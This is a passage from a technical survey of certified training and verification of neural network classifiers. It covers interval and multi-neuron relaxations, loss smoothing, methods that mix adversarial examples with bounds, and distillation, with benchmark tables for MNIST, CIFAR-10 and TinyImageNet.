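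The approximation theorem is compatible with the impossibility of exact bounds because it allows an error below a tolerance δ. For example, on a small interval [−η, η], interval bounds on |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) give [0, 2η] instead of [0, η]. This error of η is acceptable when η is below δ, but exact bounds allow no error on any box, however small. The impossibility proof for max(x, y) depends on zooming in on such a box. No finite network brings the error to zero, but one can bring it below any chosen δ, using more slices and a finer grid as δ shrinks.

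### Three points on a line

Limits of this kind also affect classification. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider as few as three points on a line. Suppose the points are −2, 0 and 2, and the middle one is in a different class from the outer two. The function |x| − 1 is negative near 0 and positive near ±2, and classifies all three points robustly for every radius below 1. If a network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1, its interval bounds on [−r, r] are [−1, 2r − 1], so intervals can prove robustness at 0 only for r below 1/2.

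Other networks do better, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that no single ReLU network, of any size or shape, has interval proofs at all three points for every radius below 1. For any one fixed radius below 1, the approximation theorem guarantees a network that works, because |x| − 1 then stays a positive distance from zero and the error can be made smaller than that distance.

They suggest that their results explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then about 60% at best, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem only weakly supports this explanation, because the benchmarks fix the radius in advance.

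A second theorem applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It considers points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating classes. If there are ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 or more points, interval analysis cannot prove such a network robust at radius r for all of them, however many neurons it has. For r = 1/2, nine points are already too many. Each time the function changes direction, it needs additional slopes that partly cancel in the output but add up in the interval bounds. Two hidden layers are enough to remove this obstacle, since such networks can approximate continuous functions with nearly exact interval bounds.

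### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations can bound the maximum exactly. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) illustrate this with the same network, y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square. A relaxation that considers the ReLU jointly with both inputs finds that ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the output is at most 1. Taking the maximum of two values at a time extends this to any number of inputs.

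However, they also proved that no convex relaxation of this kind is exact on every network, even if it computes the convex hull of each entire layer. Their example has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and

h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5), y = |h₁ − 1| + |h₂ − 1|.

The pair (h₁, h₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2). When both are positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the pair never gets near (1, 1) and y is always at least 1. But every convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where y would be 0. A relaxation that works one layer at a time can't remove this point later, so its lower bound on y is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

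Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem either. If a relaxation can treat 90% of a network's layers jointly, we can still separate the two halves of the example by inserting enough identity layers, which output their inputs unchanged, between them. The same holds for every share below 100%, and the result extends to sigmoid and tanh networks. Mao, Zhang and Vechev call this the universal convex barrier because the older convex relaxation barrier concerned only single-neuron relaxations.

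They describe two ways around it. One is to add layers that clip the network's output to its true range. Clipping doesn't change the function on the chosen inputs, but it removes spurious values from the bounds. This is impractical because building the layers requires the exact bounds that the verifier is meant to compute.

This rewriting works even with intervals on one fixed box, although the paper presents it as something that single-neuron relaxations can't achieve. On the unit square, intervals bound the maximum m = y + ReLU(x − y) by [0, 2], and clipping it as 1 − ReLU(1 − m) gives the exact range, [0, 1]. On the smaller square [0, 1/2]², the clipped network's bounds are still [0, 1], while the exact range is [0, 1/2]. Multi-neuron relaxations have a clearer advantage for the maximum itself, because they are exact on every box with the same network.

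The other way is to split the input region until each piece remains a convex polytope after every layer. A multi-neuron relaxation that computes the hull of each layer is then exact on each piece. In branch-and-bound, this relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation, and it can need exponentially fewer. This comparison assumes that the single-neuron relaxation is used with splitting until every ReLU is stable, whereas real verifiers stop as soon as their bounds are tight enough to decide whether the property holds. Each piece also takes much more computation with a multi-neuron relaxation.

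Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest training on multi-neuron relaxations but leave the algorithms to future work. The experiments so far use CROWN and zonotopes, whose tight bounds have jumps and bends that make them hard to optimise.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues tackle the optimisation problem with Gaussian loss smoothing. They replace the loss L at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

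L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + e)], where each entry of e is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if L doesn't grow too fast. If the weights stay within a bounded region, the smoothed loss also has a limited slope. Local minima become less sharp, meaning the loss rises less between the minimum and the edge of its valley. The proof of this assumes that σ is small enough to ignore everything outside the valley, so it doesn't guarantee that a bad minimum disappears.

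CROWN's lower bound on y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, which jumps from 1 to 0 as w rises past 0, shows the effect. At w = 0.1 the bound has slope 1. Averaging it over noise changes the slope to

Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. For σ = 0.5 and w = 0.1, this is 0.58 − 0.78 = −0.20. The gradient now points towards smaller w, where the bound is higher. With σ = 0.01 the slope is still about 1, because hardly any noise reaches the jump. Too large a σ can flatten the loss or move its minimum to the wrong place.

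Computing the average exactly is out of reach for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues use two approximations. The first is policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), which needs only values of the loss. It draws random changes eᵢ, evaluates the loss at θ + eᵢ and θ − eᵢ, and estimates the gradient as proportional to

Σ eᵢ (L(θ + eᵢ) − L(θ − eᵢ)).

PGPE uses two evaluations for each direction. The experiments used 256 evaluations per step, enough for 128 directions, although even the small CNN3 has about 5,200 weights on MNIST. PGPE also adjusts σ during training. Because it never differentiates the bounds, it could in principle train on any verifier's bounds, including those from branch-and-bound.

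The second approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at randomly shifted weights. Two samples per step are enough, so it only doubles the computation. But RGS can miss jumps. In the example above, it would average slopes of 0 and 1 to get 0.58, leaving out the −0.78 from the jump, so the gradient would still point the wrong way. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't generally recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous.

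### The reversal on small networks

The table shows the certified accuracy of CNN3 in per cent, first with ordinary gradients and then with PGPE. The complete verifier MN-BaB certified all the networks.

| Relaxation | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23 → 87.02 | 77.23 → 74.00 | 37.69 → 34.09 | 25.72 → 21.75 |
| Hybrid box | 88.18 → 90.57 | 57.86 → 70.52 | – | – |
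| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 → 90.23 | 70.55 → 71.95 | 35.75 → 37.51 | 22.66 → 21.40 |
| CROWN | 90.04 → 91.53 | 66.69 → 74.28 | 36.72 → 38.95 | 22.97 → 22.19 |

Intervals give the best results in every column with ordinary gradients, but CROWN does with PGPE. Much of this reversal comes from PGPE lowering the results for intervals by three to four points. At both larger radii, the best network is still the one trained with intervals and ordinary gradients. At MNIST's smaller radius, CROWN with PGPE beats that combination by only 0.3 points.

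The starting point may also favour CROWN. PGPE is so slow that each run began with an adversarially trained network, and on such networks CROWN's bounds are far tighter than interval bounds. In a separate MNIST test, the starting network already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%. PGPE with CROWN raised it to 94.19% in 304 GPU-hours, and to 94.50% in 1,192 GPU-hours with four times as many evaluations per step.

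RGS is a fairer test because it uses the same starting weights and schedule as ordinary training. CROWN with RGS beat ordinary interval training by less than a point on MNIST at 0.1 and by more than three points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (41.14% to 37.69%). These gains are at least as large as those from PGPE, although RGS can't detect the jumps in the loss. The jumps may therefore matter less than the bends on these networks, but the two methods differ in too many ways to be sure.

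Balauca and colleagues also used PGPE to train on α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bounds. They limited the training to one adjustment per batch and a network of about 1,100 weights. On MNIST at 0.1, α-CROWN with PGPE reached 85.15%, barely above the 85.00% for CROWN with PGPE. Ordinary training reached 82.46% with intervals and 68.47% with CROWN.

### Larger networks, larger radii and the cost

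RGS is fast enough for CNN5 and for CNN5-L, a wider version with 1.25 million weights. The next table compares its certified accuracy, in per cent, with that of ordinary training on intervals and CROWN, and with that of MTL-IBP, a leading method that mixes interval bounds with adversarial examples.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Intervals | CROWN | CROWN with RGS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
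| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5 | 95.82 | 95.95 | 97.15 | 96.25 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5-L | – | – | 97.61 | 97.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5 | 45.36 | 53.16 | 54.91 | 53.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5-L | – | – | 59.34 | 56.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 55.99 | – | – | 63.24 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN5 | 13.92 | – | 19.73 | 18.07 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 19.82 | – | – | 27.73 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CNN5 | 87.71 | – | 87.04 | 88.68 |
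| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN5 | 29.12 | – | 25.25 | 29.62 |

At the small radii, CROWN with RGS beats MTL-IBP on every network trained with both methods. On CNN5-L for CIFAR-10, it leads by three points in certified accuracy and two in clean accuracy (72.64% to 70.60%). Its CNN5-L result also beats interval training on CNN7, which has about 14 times as many weights. On CNN5, CROWN bounds with ordinary gradients add 7.8 points over intervals, and smoothing adds another 1.8.

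The advantage disappears at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified accuracy of CROWN with RGS was almost four points below that of plain interval training. The main problem was that the network was less robust. Its adversarial accuracy was only 25.93%, against 29.14% for the interval-trained network, and a perfect verifier could have raised its certified accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Balauca and colleagues suspect instead that more unstable ReLUs make these networks hard to certify, so training needs the strong regularisation that intervals provide.

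A better starting point closes most of the gap. Training on intervals first and then continuing with CROWN and RGS gave a certified accuracy of 29.25% on CIFAR-10 and 88.69% on MNIST at 0.3. Both results improve on the interval-trained starting networks, and the MNIST result equals that of MTL-IBP. Part of the improvement could come from the additional training, since there was no comparison with an equally long run on intervals alone.

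The computation needed for CROWN bounds limits all these methods. One pass over CIFAR-10 takes about 2.2 GPU-hours for CNN5 with RGS, so the full schedule of 160 passes takes about 350 GPU-hours. On the same type of GPU, complete training takes one hour with intervals and a little over three with MTL-IBP. For CNN5-L, the schedule takes about 700 hours on a faster GPU. Balauca and colleagues consider training CNN7 with CROWN infeasible, but CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP reaches 63.24% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, almost four points above the best CROWN result. For now, a larger network with looser bounds is therefore the better use of computation.

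### Training on the size of the output set

Zonotopes can also enter the loss directly. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, push a zonotope through the network and penalise the size of the output set, instead of computing a loss on its worst logits as DiffAI does. With a weight κ between 0 and 1, their loss is

L = κ · (ordinary loss at the zonotope's centre) + (1 − κ) · (size of the zonotope)/ε.

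The size of a zonotope with n outputs is the square root of the sum of all its squared error coefficients, divided by n. For example, the zonotope 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄ has a size of √1.5, or about 1.22. The gradient of the size is 0.82 for the first coefficient and 0.41 for the other two, so a gradient step shrinks all three in proportion. Koller and colleagues call this a gradient set, because every point of the output set has its own gradient, which pulls it towards the centre. The penalty applies equally in all directions, including those in which the correct logit rises.

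They compared this method with interval training and the small-box method SABR. They used six-layer networks throughout and certified them with a single zonotope pass, without branch-and-bound. Each cell gives clean, adversarial and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and ε | Intervals | SABR | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 97.5 / 95.9 |
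| SVHN, 0.01 | 72.3 / 61.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 63.3 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 72.4 / 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.5 / 42.1 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 48.0 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 55.2 / 37.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 9.6 / 8.8 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 12.5 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 14.8 / 0.02 |

Set-based training has the highest clean and adversarial accuracy on all four datasets, but the highest certified accuracy only on MNIST, where its lead is smaller than the variation between runs. A complete verifier might change the ranking by certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of set-based training is 17 points below its adversarial accuracy, so more inputs could be certified. SABR's networks usually rely on branch-and-bound for certification, and intervals can certify interval-trained networks better than zonotopes do. The accuracies in this comparison are far below those that intervals and SABR reach with CNN7 and a complete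 verifier.

A test on MNIST better isolates the effect of the relaxation. With the same set-based loss, Koller and colleagues reached 96.1% certified accuracy after training with zonotopes and 95.4% after training with intervals. Clean accuracy was 98.6% with zonotopes and 97.8% with intervals. This supports the view that tighter bounds help at small radii, though they also used zonotopes to certify the networks.

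The computation zonotopes need matters less for the small networks used in control. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses zonotopes to train and verify such networks at the same time. A barrier certificate is a function that proves that a system never enters an unsafe state.

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, avoid the extra computation by changing the network. Its output is g(x) − h(x), where g and h are networks with non-negative weights, so neither ever falls when an input grows. For inputs between l and u, this gives

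g(l) − h(u) ≤ g(x) − h(x) ≤ g(u) − h(l).

Two ordinary forward passes are enough to compute the lower and upper bounds. Interval analysis would give the same bounds on this network, since the weights in g and h are non-negative and terms can't cancel inside either function. The tightness therefore comes from the choice of g and h, which training improves by penalising the width of the bounds.

For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. The bounds are [−2, 2] with g = x and h = 2 ReLU(x − 1), and [−1, 1] with g = min(x, 1) and h = ReLU(x − 1). No choice of g and h gives narrower bounds, because the width is never less than the total rise and fall of the function, which is 2 here. The bounds are exact only if the function never switches between rising and falling, much like the limit on intervals for functions of one variable.

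In their experiments, training brought the width to within 0.5% of this limit. On deep networks, the bounds were tighter than CROWN's, only 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's, and orders of magnitude faster to compute. The restricted networks were usually slightly less accurate than the baseline. On a pendulum, for instance, the three-layer restricted network explained 98.8% of the variance and the baseline explained 99.4%. Fingerhut and colleagues tested only regression and dynamical systems, so it is unknown how much the restriction would reduce accuracy in image classification.

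## What is gained by combining relaxations with adversarial examples?

Combining interval bounds with adversarial examples raises both clean and certified accuracy at small perturbation radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval training gives CNN7 a clean accuracy of 67.5% and a certified accuracy of 56.0%. De Palma and colleagues reached 80.1% and 63.8% on a CNN7 with CC-IBP, one of the combined methods. At 8/255 they gained about five points of clean accuracy, while certified accuracy stayed near 35%. The training loss of a combined method no longer guarantees robustness, so a strong verifier has to prove it after training.

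### Aiming between the attack and the bound

The combined methods aim to approximate the worst-case loss, which lies between the adversarial loss and the loss on interval bounds. Training on the adversarial loss alone produces networks that are hard to certify, while training on the interval loss alone reduces clean accuracy.

This kind of loss is unsound because some allowed perturbation may cause a higher loss than the one training minimises, so a low training loss no longer proves robustness. The final certificates are still valid, since the verifier computes its own sound bounds for each test image. De Palma and colleagues certified their CC-IBP networks with three verifiers of increasing strength. The table gives the certified accuracy in per cent, and its middle column uses the better of the interval and CROWN bounds.

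| Dataset and ε | Intervals | Intervals or CROWN | Branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.30 | 96.37 | 98.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00 | 52.37 | 63.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.02 | 34.02 | 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05 | 23.58 | 26.39 |

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, interval bounds certify none of the test images, even though they were part of the training loss. At 8/255, they certify nearly as many images as branch-and-bound does, because the training loss gave these bounds much more weight.

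### Attacks on hidden layers

COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) runs attacks inside a relaxation of a hidden layer. Training starts with ordinary attacks on the pixels and then proceeds layer by layer. At each stage, COLT freezes the layers up to a certain depth and propagates a zonotope through them. PGD searches the resulting zonotope for the point with the highest loss, and the remaining layers train on that point.

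Suppose that a high y is bad in the earlier network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). An attack on the inputs can reach y = 2, the true maximum. An attack on the hidden layer can reach 3, because the DeepZ zonotope for the two ReLU outputs contains points where they add up to 3, while interval bounds would give 4. The hidden-layer attack can therefore find points that no input produces, and training on them prepares the network for a verifier that has to allow for such points too. The loss still isn't a sound bound, because PGD can miss the worst point in the zonotope.

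On CIFAR-10, COLT certifies more images than interval training at 2/255 but fewer at 8/255.

TAPS, a 2023 method by Mao and colleagues, also attacks a hidden layer but trains the whole network at once. Melis and colleagues describe it as splitting the network into two parts, using intervals to bound the output of the first and running PGD on the second within the resulting box. The attack tends to underestimate the worst case, which partly offsets the intervals' overestimate.

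For example, suppose that the first part outputs h₁ and h₂, both in [0, 2], and the second part computes

ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁),

which equals |h₁ − h₂|. Intervals bound each term by 2 and the sum by 4. An attack on the box finds the true maximum of 2. To train the first part as well, TAPS passes the gradient at the attacked point back to the bounds of the box.

TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, which takes a lot of computation. If an ordinary training step takes time T, t of which goes into the first part, then Melis and colleagues put a TAPS step with M attack steps and K classes at

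2t + K(M + 1)(T − t).

With ten classes, eight attack steps and a split halfway through the computation, this is 46T. A method that computes one attack and one set of interval bounds for the whole network needs (M + 2)T, or 10T.

### A penalty on unstable ReLUs

IBP-R, from 2022, keeps adversarial training and adds a penalty. De Palma writes its loss as

adversarial loss + weight · (area of the ReLU relaxations).

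The triangle relaxation has an area of 2 when the bounds are −2 and 2, but only 0.875 when they are −3.5 and 0.5. The area is zero once the ReLU is stable, so penalizing it pushes ReLUs towards stability, which makes branch-and-bound easier.

IBP-R also searches for adversarial examples in a larger region than the one it targets for robustness. For a target radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD searches a box of radius 4.2/255. De Palma and colleagues adopted this larger attack for their own methods at 2/255 to give the adversarial examples more influence on training.

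### A small box around the attack

SABR keeps interval bounds but applies them to a smaller region. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, compute the loss for each image as follows:

1. Run PGD in the full box of radius ε to find an adversarial example.
2. Choose a smaller radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Move the adversarial example inwards until a box of radius λε around it fits inside the full box.
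4. Compute interval bounds for this small box, and use them in the cross-entropy loss.

For a pixel with value 0.50, a radius ε of 0.10 and λ = 0.4, the full range is [0.40, 0.60], and the attack moves the pixel to 0.60. The small box has radius 0.04, so its centre moves back to 0.56 and it covers [0.52, 0.60]. The interval bounds hold for every point of the small box but may not hold for the rest of the full box, which could contain a worse perturbation.

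Shrinking the box can reduce the looseness more than proportionally. In a linear layer, the output width is proportional to the input width, but in a ReLU it can shrink faster. For example, if a ReLU's input interval is centred at −1 with radius 3, the input is [−4, 2] and the output is [0, 2], which has width 2. Halving the radius to 1.5 gives the input [−2.5, 0.5] and the output [0, 0.5], which is a quarter as wide.

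Müller and colleagues prove that the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width whenever the centres of the input intervals tend to be negative. They found that the centres do tend to be negative in trained networks, where more ReLUs are inactive than active. Most linear and convolutional layers widened intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, so slightly narrower intervals in early layers can lead to much narrower ones at the output.

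The lower bound on a logit difference is roughly its value at the centre of the box minus the radius of the output interval. The value at the centre measures accuracy near the attack, and the radius measures how hard the network is to certify. A smaller box reduces the radius, so training also gives more weight to accuracy.

STAPS combines SABR with TAPS by using SABR's small box as the input to the first part of the network. Like TAPS, it requires a lot of computation. De Palma and colleagues list about 39 hours of training for STAPS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 5 hours for their own methods, although on different hardware.

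### Mixing margins or mixing losses

To identify what these designs have in common, De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single number α between 0 and 1 controls it and the loss rises continuously with α, from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the loss on sound bounds at α = 1. SABR meets this definition, with λ as α.

They then built three simpler expressive losses. Write z for the logit differences at the adversarial example and z̲ for their interval lower bounds.

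- **CC-IBP** mixes the logit differences and computes the loss on (1 − α)z + αz̲.
- **MTL-IBP** mixes the losses: (1 − α) · (adversarial loss) + α · (interval loss).
- **Exp-IBP** mixes the logarithms of the losses, which gives (adversarial loss)¹⁻ᵅ · (interval loss)ᵅ.

Suppose there are two classes, and so only one logit difference, or margin. The margin is 2 at the adversarial example, its interval bound is −6, and α is 0.1. The adversarial loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13, and the interval loss is log(1 + e⁶), or 6.00. CC-IBP first computes a combined margin of 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 6 = 1.2 and then a loss of log(1 + e⁻¹·²), or 0.26. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.9 · 0.13 + 0.1 · 6.00, or 0.71.

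The same α therefore has quite different effects. The last two columns of the table show how fast each loss falls as one margin rises and the other stays fixed.

| Loss | Value | Rate for the adversarial margin | Rate for the interval margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp-IBP | 0.19 | 0.158 | 0.003 |
| CC-IBP | 0.26 | 0.208 | 0.023 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.71 | 0.107 | 0.100 |

MTL-IBP pushes the interval bound up about four times as strongly as CC-IBP, and Exp-IBP hardly pushes it up. This fits the values of α that De Palma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which were 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP.

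The CC-IBP loss also becomes less sensitive to the bound once the network resists attacks well. If the adversarial margin grows to 5, the mixed margin is 3.9, and the loss falls by only 0.002 per unit of interval margin, down from 0.023. For MTL-IBP, this rate stays at 0.100.

The example also shows why these losses are unsound. If the true smallest margin is 1, the worst-case loss is 0.31. CC-IBP and Exp-IBP underestimate it, while MTL-IBP overestimates it.

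Fan and Li had already added the two losses in 2021, using the sum with α = 0.5 as a baseline in a layer-by-layer procedure similar to COLT. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds certified 26.22% of the test images for their network. De Palma and colleagues used the same α in MTL-IBP and certified 34.61% with interval bounds. They attribute the difference to dropping the layer-by-layer training and adopting the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues.

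### How much weight the bounds should get

Lowering α from 1 first raises certified accuracy and then sharply reduces it. The table shows this for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The first row is the interval-trained network from CTBENCH, and the middle rows are CC-IBP networks. The last row is an adversarially trained network from De Palma, with certified accuracy measured on only the first 500 test images.

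| α | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| 0.01 | 80.0 | 63.7 |
| 0.003 | 81.9 | 61.1 |
| 0 | 88.2 | 1.2 |

A verifier can certify a network on an image only if the network classifies that image correctly and robustly. With a large α, the constraints from interval training prevent this for many images. Lowering α removes some of the constraints, so the network becomes robust on more images. The bounds also get looser, but branch-and-bound can compensate until there are too many cases to split. Beyond that point, the network may still resist attacks on more images, but the verifier can prove robustness on fewer of them.

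Melis and colleagues saw the same pattern on TinyImageNet with a related loss. As they lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 in eight steps, clean and adversarial accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

The best α depends on the verifier and the radius. A weaker verifier needs tighter bounds and therefore a larger α. At a radius of 8/255, where branch-and-bound is less effective, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs around α = 0.5 for all three losses.

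The attack matters more at the smaller radius. De Palma and colleagues replaced the adversarial example in CC-IBP with the unperturbed image and raised α to compensate. Certified accuracy fell from 63.8% to 38.8% at 2/255, and from 35.3% to 33.2% at 8/255. The same change turns MTL-IBP into the loss of Gowal and colleagues with a fixed weight, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 36.1%.

The strength of the attack makes less difference. At 2/255, CC-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 62.9% with a single-step attack and 63.8% with eight steps. The single-step attack reduced training time by about 40%. At 8/255, the single-step attack did slightly better.

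### Closeness to the true worst case

Müller and colleagues attribute SABR's success to its closer approximation of the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. They couldn't compute the true worst-case loss, so they ran branch-and-bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference of 100 images and used the resulting bounds instead. For each method, they compared the value of α whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound loss with the value that gave the lowest sum of clean and branch-and-bound loss.

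At 2/255, the closest approximation was not the best choice for any of the three methods tested. The table gives clean and certified test accuracy, in per cent, after retraining on all the training images.

| Method | Closest approximation | Lowest sum of losses |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 81.93 / 61.12 | 79.95 / 63.70 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.86 / 62.43 | 79.26 / 63.33 |
| SABR | 81.48 / 60.01 | 79.69 / 63.33 |

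At this radius, the better networks came from losses that overestimated the branch-and-bound loss, which is itself at least as high as the true worst-case loss. Some overestimation therefore seems to help. At 8/255, the better networks came from losses below the branch-and-bound loss. This result is harder to interpret because 15 seconds of branch-and-bound may leave a bound well above the true worst-case loss, so a lower loss could be more accurate.

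In the SABR runs at 2/255, the attack and the small box could range over a radius of 4.2/255, so the small box could lie well outside the region the network is meant to withstand. SABR still did better than in the original paper, which reported 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the small box works because it contains the worst allowed perturbation.

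Careful tuning seems to matter more than the choice between these losses. On TinyImageNet, Müller and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 20.46% for SABR with λ = 0.4. De Palma and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01, strengthened a penalty on large weights, and reached 25.85%. CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP all reached between 26.0% and 26.4%. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because De Palma and colleagues tuned on the same images they used for evaluation.

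The evidence supports the claim that a successful loss needs an adjustable balance between attacks and bounds. This is slightly weaker than the conclusion of De Palma and colleagues, that expressivity makes a loss successful. IBP-R is not expressive, since its penalty never becomes the interval loss, but when De Palma later tuned it on TinyImageNet, its certified accuracy was 25.95%, within the noise of the 26.45% for CC-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, IBP-R was almost three points below CC-IBP.

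### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use distillation to try to carry over some of the high clean accuracy of adversarial training. Both train one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which has the same architecture and was trained adversarially.

CC-Dist, by De Palma, compares the two networks' features, which are the outputs of the neurons just before the last linear layer. Its loss is

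CC-IBP loss + β Σⱼ max((aⱼ − tⱼ)², (bⱼ − tⱼ)²).

Here tⱼ is a feature of the teacher on the unperturbed image. CC-Dist computes aⱼ and bⱼ by mixing the student's feature at the adversarial example with its interval lower and upper bounds, respectively, using the same α as CC-IBP. If that feature is 1 at the adversarial example and its interval bounds are 0 and 4, then α = 0.1 gives a = 0.9 and b = 1.3. With a teacher value of 1.2, the penalty is the larger of 0.3² and 0.1², or 0.09. Minimizing the sum draws the student's features towards the teacher's and tightens their bounds.

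De Palma trained each network six times with and without distillation. The table gives the average accuracies in per cent. ImageNet64 is the version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images.

| Dataset and ε | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 | 81.59 | 63.51 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 | 55.18 | 34.89 | 35.05 |
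| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 | 43.86 | 26.45 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 | 28.62 | 13.56 | 14.12 |

All the gains are larger than the noise except the certified gain at 8/255. De Palma also added distillation to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised their clean accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points and their certified accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9, although only the certified gain for MTL-IBP was larger than the noise. At 8/255, neither SABR nor MTL-IBP improved significantly.

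The benefit may be smaller at 8/255 because the gap between teacher and student is larger. One teacher had a clean accuracy of 78.2% at this radius and its student 55.1%, compared with 88.2% and 81.6% at 2/255. De Palma also suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

### Distilling probabilities instead of features

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, applies distillation only to the adversarial part of the loss:

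L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the image ‖ student on the adversarial example) + α · (interval loss).

The KL divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. Melis and colleagues prove that its gradient is the same as that of the adversarial training loss with the teacher's probabilities as labels.

This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 88% to the correct class and 12% to the other, the student matches these probabilities when its margin is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. In the two-class example, the adversarial margin is already 2, so the distillation term no longer pushes it up. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

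AD-CERT isn't strictly expressive either, because the KL term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss. To compare it with CC-Dist, Melis and colleagues trained networks with both methods, using the same teachers, code and settings, and certified them with the same verifier. The table shows clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and ε | AD-CERT | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.20 | 81.04 / 59.80 |
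| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49 / 35.60 | 54.32 / 34.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38 / 27.68 | 43.79 / 23.57 |

AD-CERT certifies more images in every row, by as much as 5.4 points, while CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy. But the comparison used AD-CERT's settings, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. De Palma's own CC-Dist networks had certified accuracies of 64.43%, 35.05% and 27.61% on these benchmarks. AD-CERT beats those figures by less than a point each, and CC-Dist still leads by about two points in clean accuracy.

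Melis and colleagues point out that the two most important settings, the weight of the interval bounds and the penalty on large weights, match De Palma's. They consider the teacher the main remaining difference. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they tried four teachers, and AD-CERT certified 0.8 to 1.5 points more than CC-Dist with each. They report no such test for the other two benchmarks, where the gaps are much larger. The comparison is therefore good evidence that AD-CERT has a small advantage on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but weak evidence that it has a large one on the other two benchmarks.

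A robust teacher may not be essential to AD-CERT. At 8/255, it certified 35.85% of the images with an adversarially trained teacher and 35.37% with an ordinary one. CC-IBP, which has no teacher, certified 34.80%. Some of the gain may come from training on probabilities instead of hard labels, but single runs are not enough to confirm differences this small.

### Certified losses as a defence against attacks

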